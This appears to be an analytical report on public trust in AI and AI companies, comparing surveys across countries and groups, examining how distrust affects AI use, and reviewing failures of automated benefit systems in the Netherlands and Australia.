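Gallup found a drop between 2025 and 2026, but Pew found none between August 2024 and February 2026, as the share with at least some confidence in US companies went from 32% to 33%. The two results are compatible because they cover different periods. Gallup's figure rose in both 2024 and 2025, and after the drop it was still slightly above its 2024 level. Average net trust in the AI brands Laughlin tracks also fell after October 2025, but at 8.5 in April 2026 it was still above its January 2025 level of 6.2. In spring 2026, trust was low and had fallen from a recent peak, but it was no lower than two years earlier.

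All of these surveys ended by mid-May, so they don't reflect the constant stream of stories about AI swarms "breaking containment" that Gault describes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that opinion had worsened by September, so the spring figures for trust in companies may not have held in the autumn.

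Chatbot use grew without a rise in trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The 2024 question was worded slightly differently, but that is unlikely to account for the 16-point increase.

### Young adults

Pew's national figure for concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern shifted between age groups. It rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

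Young adults' trust in businesses also fell. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. If each survey had about 500 respondents of that age and a design effect of 1.8, the standard error of the 10-point fall is about 3.6 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Other polls found young people more negative about AI than older people. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Laughlin found that net trust in AI brands was 4.1 among Generation Z and 17.7 among millennials, the next generation up.

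Fear for jobs can't fully explain the gap between age groups, though it may matter more to people who are starting their careers. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% to 73%. But Gallup found that this fear also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84% in a year, while Pew found that concern about AI fell among those aged 50 to 64 over roughly the same period. Part of the gap may not be about AI, since Laughlin notes that Generation Z tends to trust consumer brands less in general.

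Lack of experience doesn't explain it either. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, about twice the share among older adults.

### Party, income, gender and use

Party differences have reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
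|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

The national figure for companies was 59% in both years. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Confidence in the government rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, as one would expect if people were partly rating the president. Confidence in companies shifted in the same directions, but by less. People may now associate AI companies with the administration, though the survey did not test this.

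General worry about AI shows the same reversal. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats from 2021. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found the parties level, at 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats. A year later Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Recent polls differ on whether Republicans' trust has fallen. In Gallup's survey, their trust in businesses fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. In Laughlin's, their trust in AI brands held at about 18 while Democrats' fell from above 12 to 7.4. Republicans could think worse of how businesses in general use AI without thinking worse of the brands, but two surveys are not enough to establish that.

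Income divides Americans on trust in AI more than party does. Laughlin finds that net trust in AI brands is 23.7 among people earning $100,000 or more and 7.8 among those earning under $50,000, a gap of 16 points. The gap between Republicans and Democrats over the same two months was 8 points. On whether "AI companies" will use AI responsibly, the income gap is 33 points, from +11 to −22.

American men trust AI brands more than American women do, by 15.6 to 8.7. Men's net trust in ChatGPT is 9 points higher than women's in the United States, but the average gap across the 28 countries that Morning Consult tracks is only 0.2 points, and women trust it more than men do in 16 of them.

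Anthropic found that "integrated users", the 6% or so who use AI daily both at work and in private life, trusted AI companies more than the general public did. But they also trusted every other institution in the survey more, and nearly two-thirds were early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Their trust in AI companies may therefore have little to do with using AI. About as many of them wanted the government involved (74%) as everyone else (71%).

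### Companies compared with other institutions

Surveys by Anthropic and Morning Consult give opposite results on whether Americans trust AI companies more than the government. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last (15%), behind state and local government (19%), the federal government and international bodies (both 20%), and independent experts (43%). In Morning Consult's net scores for using AI responsibly (Laughlin), AI companies (−14) ranked above state and local government (−22) and the federal government (−28).

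The surveys asked about different tasks, which probably explains much of this. Laughlin asked about institutions as users of AI, and a government that uses AI can watch people, tax them or deny them benefits. Anthropic asked who should make decisions about the technology, which is closer to a government's ordinary job. A person could sensibly want Congress to set rules for AI and not want the police to use it. Pew asked whether the government can regulate AI *effectively*, which is mostly about ability. 25% had at least some confidence in the government, 8 points fewer than in companies.

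Health-care providers had the best net score of any institution in Laughlin's survey, followed by schools and universities (−3), employers (−6), banks (−7) and retailers (−11). Large technology companies (−18) did worse than AI companies. But people do not accept every use of AI by a relatively trusted institution. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

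Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. In the United States, Laughlin ranks AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories of brands. On average, 25.5% of the people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 32.2% for tobacco. Hard seltzers and prescription medicines rank just above AI, and hair-removal waxing ranks higher still, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that people think an industry is dangerous.

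### Differences between countries

Americans' low trust is unusual. In March and April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). On average, 54% did. The United States was lowest at 31%, followed by Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%), and Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%) were highest. Fewer people, 48% across all countries, trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

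Even the American figure depends on the survey. Pew's international poll, also from spring 2025, found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos found 31%, and in Pew's February 2026 survey, 25% had at least some confidence. Comparisons between countries should therefore come from a single survey.

Net trust in ChatGPT varies even more widely, from 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India to 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. Laughlin's figures don't support his conclusion that distrust is almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world, because the Netherlands (10.0) and Sweden (10.5) score below the United Kingdom (11.2). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), based on 32 countries, does find English-speaking countries more nervous and less excited than most. In Gallup's survey with Microsoft, which Gault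 describes and which covers 37 countries so far, the Netherlands is also near the top for worry.

Negative feelings about AI can also coexist with trust in it within the same country. The United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories were the only places in the Gallup survey where negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones. Yet Egyptians' net trust in ChatGPT is 54.7, three times the American figure. A senior Gallup scientist told Gault that widespread stress in a country may affect how people feel about AI. The survey's trust question covers only whether AI provides accurate information.

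Two Edelman figures for trust in AI companies, 53% worldwide and 35% in the United States, are still cited as if they were current. Both appear to date from 2024, so they cannot show where trust stood in 2026. The public-relations firm's 53% is also easy to confuse with two unrelated 53% figures in Stanford HAI's chapter. One is the share of employees who trust AI at work in a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The other is the median share of people across 25 countries who trust the European Union to regulate AI.

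### Why trust is higher in much of Asia

Asian culture explains too little of the difference in trust between countries. Japan's net trust in ChatGPT is 21.0, about the same as Germany's and Italy's. Trust is also high outside Asia. The average is 51 in South America and 62 in Africa, compared with 50 across eight Asian countries.

**Income and growth.** Of the 15 countries that trust ChatGPT most, only Saudi Arabia and South Korea are rich. Economic growth matches trust less closely than income does. Poland scores 21.3 after decades of fast growth, while South Africa scores 50.2 after ten years of almost none. People may also trust AI where they expect it to create jobs. In an Ipsos survey for Google, 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, whereas over 60% in India, Nigeria and Mexico expected it to create more than it eliminates, but so did over 60% in Japan.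 *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also describes a Pew survey of 37 countries in which pessimism about jobs was the more common view.

**Politics.** People who trust their government to regulate AI may feel safer using AI products. In the 22 countries covered by both surveys, Ipsos's figures for trust in government regulation correlate strongly with Morning Consult's for trust in ChatGPT (about 0.68). Income or a general readiness to trust could also produce this correlation, and there are large exceptions. South Koreans have below-average trust in their government's regulation (46%) but high trust in ChatGPT (47.1), while Poles have above-average trust in regulation (61%) but low trust in ChatGPT (21.3). Another political explanation is that people in less free countries avoid criticizing the authorities in surveys. This could inflate Singapore's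 81% for trust in government regulation, but it can hardly explain why Vietnamese respondents give an American chatbot a score of 59.6.

**Answering styles.** People in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, but this can't account for the enthusiasm about AI in China and Indonesia. Stanford HAI reports that these two countries had the highest levels of excitement about AI and that fewer than half of respondents there were nervous about it. If the tendency to agree were the main reason for the high scores, respondents would also have agreed that AI makes them nervous. A stable habit also can't explain rapid changes, such as the rise in net trust in Google's Gemini between April 2025 and April 2026, which was 31 points in Vietnam and 26 in South Korea. Answering styles could still add several points to a country's score, and neither survey corrects for them.

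Online polls in poorer countries reach mostly educated city dwellers, who may like AI more than other people there do. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated, though the differences between countries persisted after the researchers controlled for age and education.

Trust does not always rise with use. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by 15.5 points in a year, and trust rose too. Use also rose in the United States, but net trust in ChatGPT fell there by 1.4 points. Stanford HAI also notes that a larger share of the population uses AI in richer countries, most of which have lower trust in it.

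A country's income level fits the pattern best, but poorer countries also tend to have younger populations, different news coverage and different jobs, and comparing a few dozen national averages cannot separate the effects of these factors.

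## How to estimate the effect of distrust on AI use

AI use has grown while trust in AI has stayed low or fallen. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 17 countries from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with surveys from late 2024. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% and the share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%.

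These trends don't rule out an effect of distrust on use, because use might have grown even faster if trust had not fallen. The trends also cover different kinds of AI. Most employees who use AI use general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT. But the 2022 survey had no questions about generative AI, so the trend in willingness to rely covers only AI in general, AI in health care and AI in human resources. Someone could lose trust in hiring software and still start using a chatbot.

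The figures for individual countries suggest a link between trust and use. Average trust in AI at work rose only in the United States, from 4.1 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and use also rose most there, from 37% to 66% of employees. Trust fell most in Japan, from 4.2 to 3.6, and use barely rose there, from 49% to 51%. Across all 17 countries, the change in trust and the change in use correlate strongly, at about 0.75. But this correlation comes from a few rounded averages, and use could hardly rise in China and India, where about nine in ten employees already used AI. The correlation also fits two explanations equally well. Employees who kept their trust may have been more willing to take up AI, or using AI may have kept their trust from falling.

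### The Melbourne and KPMG study

The 2024 survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 from an online panel in each. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for it, and a University of Melbourne team ran it independently. Each person answered questions about one of four subjects, assigned at random: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in human resources, or AI in general.

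In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% of respondents used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% must therefore have used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The survey defines regular use broadly, counting anyone who deliberately used AI every few months. Only 38% used it at least weekly, and 20% never used it. Gillespie and colleagues describe 54% of respondents as wary, which combines the 35% who were unwilling to trust AI with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling.

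Finland had the lowest trust of any country surveyed, with about a quarter willing to trust AI, yet 55% of Finns used it regularly. In Hungary, just over half were willing to trust it and half used it. People may use AI they don't trust partly because they judge its ability separately from its safety. Across all countries, 65% thought AI systems were accurate and helpful, while 52% thought they were safe and ethical.

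Among individuals, trust in AI correlates at 0.70 with acceptance of it and at 0.48 with use. Gillespie and colleagues also asked how much confidence people had in universities, health-care institutions, technology companies, other businesses and government to develop and use AI in the public interest. This confidence, the survey's closest measure of trust in developers and deployers, correlates with use at 0.40. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in use associated with each measure, which is 23% for trust in AI and 16% for confidence in organizations. Most of the variation in use is therefore associated with other factors.

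The study's statistical model estimates how well four groups of beliefs predict trust in AI, and how well those beliefs and trust together predict acceptance. Its coefficients are in standard deviations. The coefficient from trust to acceptance is 0.43, so people one standard deviation higher in trust tend to be 0.43 standard deviations higher in acceptance, if the other predictors are equal. The last column of the table shows the sum of each belief's direct link with acceptance and its indirect link through trust.

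| Belief | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws are adequate and organizations will use AI well | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| The respondent understands AI and has training in it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Confidence in laws and organizations predicts trust far better than worry about risks does. The predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust, which is so high that the questions probably overlap. For example, someone who says that companies will use AI in the public interest has already largely answered the trust questions. The model also estimates only acceptance of AI, not use, so a company can't work out from it how many customers it would lose if trust fell.

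### Why the correlations do not show cause

Gillespie and colleagues call these beliefs "drivers" of trust, but they warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from people's answers to a single survey. Trust may well increase use, but several other things could produce the same correlation of 0.48.

Using AI may build trust, as people find that it works. Higher income may increase both trust and use. More than 80% of people with high incomes use AI regularly, compared with less than half of those with low incomes, and high earners are also about twice as likely to trust it. The questions about trust are also similar to questions about use. People are asked how willing they are to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it, and those who do both every day are likely to say they are willing.

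A general liking for AI could account for the whole correlation between trust and use. If liking correlated at 0.7 with both trust and use, the two would correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) even if neither affected the other.

The correlation could also be too low. Heavy users see more of AI's mistakes, and if that makes them less trusting, it will hide some of the deterrent effect of distrust. Lucau and colleagues cite a Danish study in which people's experience with generative AI was unrelated to their trust in it, and people who recognized its limits thought it less reliable. They also cite surveys in which the share of Danes using generative AI privately rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of trust in AI stayed low.

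A researcher can adjust for income, age and training. It is much harder to know whether to adjust for how much people like AI. If they like AI because they trust it, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### Is trust a cause or a consequence?

Risk researchers had this argument over genetically modified food. One camp holds that trust leads people to accept the food. Few shoppers can assess its safety, so they rely on scientists and regulators, and those who trust these experts see smaller risks and larger benefits. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* reports that Michael Siegrist proposed a causal model of this general kind in 1999 and 2000, in which trust, perceived risks and perceived benefits explain acceptance of gene technology.

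The rival view is that people answer every question about a technology from a general feeling about it. Somebody who dislikes genetically modified food will call it risky and useless and say that its regulators do a bad job. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, tested both accounts on three datasets on the British public. General feeling, which psychologists call affect, accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. They concluded that trust in regulators reflected how acceptable people found the food rather than determining it.

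This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for the causal account, since surveys don't show which attitude came first. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledges that most studies in his field are surveys, which provide limited information about cause. He also concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people, so it could easily be different for AI. People who use a chatbot for a week get direct evidence about what it can do, while shoppers never got such evidence about the safety of a tomato, so feelings about AI may depend more on experience.

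Which view is right affects how a company can win back customers after losing their trust. Suppose a developer leaks its customers' conversations but its chatbot works as well as before. If trust affects use directly, some customers will leave, and the company might win them back by showing that it has fixed its security. If a general feeling drives both trust and use, customers who still like the chatbot will keep using it, even if they say they distrust the company. Persuading the rest that the company is honest would do little unless they also came to like the chatbot.

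### Trust in institutions and trust in AI

Huang and colleagues had each of their 405 Chinese respondents rate both DeepSeek and ChatGPT. A general liking for AI should raise both ratings, so it can't easily explain a gap between them. DeepSeek's lead in emotional trust was 0.09 points on a five-point scale (3.20 against 3.11) among people with low trust in the government's handling of AI, and 0.43 points (3.68 against 3.25) among those with high trust. The gap in trust in the models' competence changed less, from −0.02 to 0.19 points.

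Trust in a government may therefore carry over to AI from the same country, and it seems to affect warmth towards a model more than judgements of its competence. But national pride could produce the same pattern if it makes people both trust their government and favour Chinese products. The study also can't show whether distrust stops people from using AI, because it was limited to people who had used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product in the previous three months.

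Opportunity explains the gap in use between Denmark and Romania better than trust does. Danes are far more likely to have used generative AI but trust AI no more than Romanians do. In Lucau and colleagues' breakdown of use by purpose, Romania's rate is 43% of Denmark's for private use but only 19% for use at work and in formal education. In another survey, 89% of Danes and 56% of Romanians said they had the skills to use digital technologies in daily life.

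The gap is widest among people with little education. In that group, 26.6% of Danes aged 25 to 64 had used generative AI, compared with 2.6% of Romanians. Distrust is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference when average trust is about the same in both countries, although the comparison doesn't include separate trust figures for less-educated people.

Confidence in AI governance doesn't consistently match use in the two countries either. More Romanians than Danes thought existing safeguards were adequate (47% against 36%), but far fewer had confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest (roughly 43% against 71%). With only two countries, almost any difference between them could explain the gap in use.

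### Experiments on trust and use

An experiment can show whether distrust affects AI use if it changes how much people trust AI. In spring 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 US adults three short texts on language, medicine and dating. A random half read about advances in AI, and the rest read about scientific advances without AI. After each text, people rated how much they agreed that they trusted the advance.

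The AI texts produced less trust in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. But the paired texts differed in more than whether they involved AI. On dating, one group read about chatbots such as Replika, which people use as romantic partners, and the other read about the role of the hormone oxytocin in love. Trusting a companion chatbot is very different from trusting a finding about hormones, so much of the difference in dating may have little to do with AI. The medical texts were a closer match (software that detects cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer), and they produced the smallest difference. Every group read a text, so the experiment also can't show whether news about AI lowers trust compared with no news.

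Nikolova and Angrisani also asked people how excited and afraid they felt, how well they understood the advance and whether they thought it could benefit humanity. In medicine, these four answers accounted statistically for about 90% of the difference in trust, and excitement alone for about half. This fits Poortinga and Pidgeon's view that feelings come before trust. However, people reported both after reading the same text, so some may have felt excited about an advance because they trusted it.

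The experiment measured trust, not use. To estimate the effect on use, researchers would have to change trust and then record how much people use AI. They could show a random half of a chatbot's customers an accurate report that the developer had broken a privacy promise, then compare how much the two halves used the chatbot over the next three months. Suppose the report lowered trust in the developer by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and reduced the share of customers who use the chatbot weekly from 60% to 57%. Dividing 3 percentage points by 0.5 gives an estimated drop of 6 percentage points in weekly use for each point of trust lost.

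The division is valid only if the report affects use only by changing trust in the developer. If the report also convinced people that chatbots in general are useless, the estimate would be too high. The study would also need about 4,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57%.

### When distrust changes a decision

Distrust can end one use of AI and leave another untouched. Suppose that a person uses AI for a task if

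*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit, *p* is the chance of harm as she perceives it, and *L* is the loss if the harm happens. Distrust raises *p*.

Suppose a user gets a benefit of 5 from drafting an email with AI and would lose 20 from an embarrassing mistake. If she thinks the chance of a mistake is 5%, her expected loss is 1. If a scandal raises her estimate to 20%, her expected loss is 4, which is still less than the benefit, so she keeps using AI. For medical advice, suppose the benefit is 50 and the loss from a serious error is 5,000. If she thinks the chance of an error is 0.5%, her expected loss is 25, and she uses AI. If she thinks the chance is 2%, her expected loss is 100, and she stops.

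Her estimate of the chance of harm quadrupled in both cases, but this changed her decision only where the estimate crossed the threshold *B*/*L*, which is 25% for the email and 1% for the medical advice. If a survey asked whether she used AI at least every few months, her answer would not change, so to detect the effect of distrust, researchers should ask about use for particular tasks, including risky ones. They should also expect small changes in trust to affect use a lot for tasks where many people are close to the threshold, and very little for other tasks.

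She might also keep asking for medical advice but start checking it. Suppose checking with a pharmacist removes nine-tenths of the risk but takes time and trouble she values at 30. When she puts the risk at 0.5%, unchecked advice is worth 25 to her (50 − 25) and checked advice 17.5 (50 − 30 − 2.5), so she doesn't check. At 2%, unchecked advice is worth −50 and checked advice 10, so distrust makes her check the advice without reducing her use.

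The loss in this calculation includes only harm that she can avoid by not using AI, and many worries about AI are about other harms. For instance, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of people worry that AI content and bots are manipulating elections, which one person can't prevent by not using AI herself. A person who thinks that AI companies are damaging democracy or destroying other people's jobs has a reason to vote for regulation but little selfish reason to give up a useful chatbot. This probably explains much of why heavy use and low trust go together.

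### Refusal and abandonment

Distrust can have kept at most the share of people who never use AI from using it at all. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, that share was 20%. The limit is much higher for the whole population. Lucau and colleagues use figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, because they represent everyone. These figures show that in 2025 about 67% of people in the EU had not used generative AI in the previous three months. Many of them may have had no occasion to use it. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 37% of people who were neither working nor studying used AI regularly, while 58% of workers used it regularly for their jobs.

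Workplace surveys detect forbidden use of AI better than refusal to use it. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who use AI whether they had broken their employer's rules on AI, for example by putting sensitive company information into a public AI tool. Rule-breaking was more common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) than where they had no policy (33%). Only 6% of employees reported a ban, and some employers may have imposed one because staff were already misusing AI. But bans don't stop everyone, so an organization that distrusts a developer can't assume that its staff have stopped using the developer's products.

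Surveys of current users also leave out people who tried AI and gave up. An employer can check its records for staff who used a tool in the first month but not in the third, and ask them why they stopped. "It was no use for my work" and "I didn't want the company to have my data" are both reasons for giving up, but only the second is about trust in an organization.

### Use without choice

Gillespie and colleagues counted intentional use, which includes use that a manager requires. Employees can also feel pressure to use AI when no one orders them to, and 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use it at work.

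When some people are required to use AI, the average effect of distrust on use understates its effect on people who have a choice. If distrust reduces use by 20 percentage points among people who can choose, and 40% of a workforce cannot, the average reduction across the workforce will be only 12 points. Surveys should therefore ask whether people could have done the task without AI and what would have happened if they had refused to use it.

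People often have even less choice when a deployer uses AI on them. Job applicants can seldom ask an employer to switch off its screening software, and benefit claimants can't take their claims to another agency. A Danish survey cited by Lucau and colleagues found that 40% of people were comfortable with AI-generated recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% in law and the handling of public cases. Some people don't know they are using AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 90% of respondents used social media and 47% were unaware that it relies on AI.

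People who can't refuse AI may express their distrust by asking for a human decision, appealing, complaining or resigning. An agency that introduces AI in some offices before others can compare how often people do these things in the two groups of offices. It should also ask people why they did them, because a rise in appeals may just mean that the AI is making more mistakes.

### Users who do not check

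Some people rely on AI too much, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Of the employees who use AI, 66% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. These figures include people who had rarely done so; 42% relied on unchecked output at least sometimes, and 31% made mistakes at least sometimes. The true figures may be higher, since people don't like to admit to careless work.

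Failing to check AI output is overtrust only when someone underestimates the chance of harm. Reading a trivial email three times, for example, may not be worth the effort to avoid an occasional mistake. But suppose a person thinks that medical advice from AI has a 0.5% chance of harming her, and so expects to gain 25 on average each time she uses it. If the real chance is 2%, she instead loses an average of 50 per use.

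Distrust would benefit someone who uses AI carelessly if it made her stop or check the output. A fall in use is therefore not harmful in itself, and an estimate of distrust's effect should count declines in useful, well-checked work separately from declines in careless or dangerous use.

Gillespie and colleagues think the fall in trust at work since 2022 probably reflects a "healthy recalibration" as employees came across AI's errors. That is plausible, but the 2022 and 2024 surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether the employees who saw errors were the ones who lost trust. A healthy recalibration should also lead employees to check AI's output more. In 2024 only about half said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for instance by verifying its output, but there is no comparable 2022 figure to show whether checking increased.

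## How to learn from failures by public agencies

People can't switch to another tax office if they distrust their own. Agencies can also coerce people by stopping their income, demanding money back and sending in debt collectors. An agency's failure may lower trust in the government as a whole, whereas a company's failure may help its rivals.

An agency that only counts complaints and appeals can miss distrust, because some people avoid officials. In a Dutch survey from February 2025, people with little schooling contacted the government less often than graduates, and some avoided it altogether. They may have had reasons other than distrust.

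Biały and colleagues report that people judge AI partly by whether an institution uses it for care, as in hospitals, or for control, as in policing. A benefits office does both, since it supports people and investigates them. Two notorious failures occurred when agencies in the Netherlands and Australia automated the search for overpaid benefits. A third, in England, involved school exams. Of the three systems, only the Dutch one used machine learning.

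### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so mistakes turn into debts. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax authority used from 2013. The model scored applications for the risk of error and adjusted itself as it learned from cases. It used Dutch nationality as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it.

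When the model gave a parent a high score, the tax authority suspended the payments and had the file reviewed by an official, who could not see what had raised the score. The official could label the parent a fraudster over something as small as a missing signature and demand back everything the parent had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If such a parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer parents owed more because they had received larger refunds. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud checks, which gave it a reason to keep demanding repayments.

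The model did not cause all of this. The authority had been stopping payments on suspicion since 2006, according to *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), a briefing by members of the Dutch parliament. Even if the model had been perfectly accurate, the disproportionate penalty would still have ruined parents who had forgotten a signature.

Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, who worked at the benefits directorate, wrote a memo that called the decision to stop 300 parents' payments unlawful and advised compensation. Two top officials later told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that they had not known of the memo. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation*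 (2021) reports that two Dutch news organizations reconstructed the events and alleged that the ministry had discussed the memo in crisis talks.

The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The scandal cannot explain all of those removals, because affected families already had more contact with child protection services than other families before the authority targeted them.

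The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the most seats again two months later. Redress has been slow and expensive. The government expected to compensate several thousand people but has compensated 44,000. At least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to newspaper sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Palmen now runs the redress operation as state secretary, and in September 2026 she had to intervene again to prevent delays (Nieuws.nl, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

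### Did the scandal lower trust?

*Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (Kanne and Driessen, 2021) surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults six weeks after the cabinet resigned, and 71% said the scandal had hurt their trust in the government. But in the same poll 49% trusted members of parliament, up from 43% in February 2018, the year the scandal came to light. People who say a scandal lowered their trust may only mean they disapprove of it. Voters for the two largest governing parties also reported less damage than most others, so some answers probably reflected party loyalty.

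Yearly surveys are better evidence. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* covers the general public. Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025) reports how benefit recipients grade the benefits agency's work, from 1 to 10.

| Year | Trust the House of Representatives (%) | Trust civil servants (%) | Recipients' grade for the benefits agency |
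|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 42.1 | 46.6 | 6.58 |
| 2019 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 6.64 |
| 2020 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 6.50 |
| 2021 | 42.4 | 46.2 | 6.03 |
| 2022 | 30.4 | 42.5 | 6.27 |
| 2023 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 6.05 |
| 2024 | 31.3 | 47.4 | 6.74 |
| 2025 | 24.6 | 47.1 | 6.93 |

The pandemic makes it hard to tell how much the benefits scandal affected trust in government as a whole. Trust in parliament was slightly higher in 2021 than in 2019, which seems to rule out a large effect, but trust had jumped in 2020 as people rallied behind their leaders. Snel, Engbersen and colleagues (2023), in *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, found that trust in the government then fell from 69% to 29% in a year and a half. They mention the benefits scandal as one of several concerns behind the fall, alongside immigration and the damage from gas extraction in Groningen, and national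 averages cannot separate these causes.

The agency's grade is more informative. It fell by 0.6 points between 2019 and 2021, while trust in civil servants generally did not change. The scandal may have damaged the agency's reputation without much affecting trust in other officials. The evidence is not strong, though, because the grade had also dropped to 6.10 in 2015, years before the scandal became public.

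The later recovery is harder to believe. The grade rose by 0.7 points in 2024, but the agency removed the tax authority's name from the question that same year, and some respondents may have preferred the new name. The survey also covers recipients of all benefits, so affected parents are only a small part of the sample.

None of these surveys compares affected parents with similar parents who were unaffected. Researchers have made that comparison for child protection. They started with all unaffected households that claimed childcare benefit in the same period, then narrowed the group to those with backgrounds similar to the affected households. Asking both groups about trust would give a much better estimate of the damage than any national poll.

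### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on simple arithmetic. It compared the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system averages her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and counts that as income in every fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it bills her for A$6,500 (13 × A$500) that she does not owe. The error mostly affected people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

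The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* reports that recipients had to disprove the debt and that automation made it harder to reach a case officer. When criticism grew, the government gave journalists personal information about some victims to deter others from speaking out. Wilkie (2023), a member of parliament, says he warned ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016. Legal centres also warned for years that the scheme was unlawful, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the government often ignored them.

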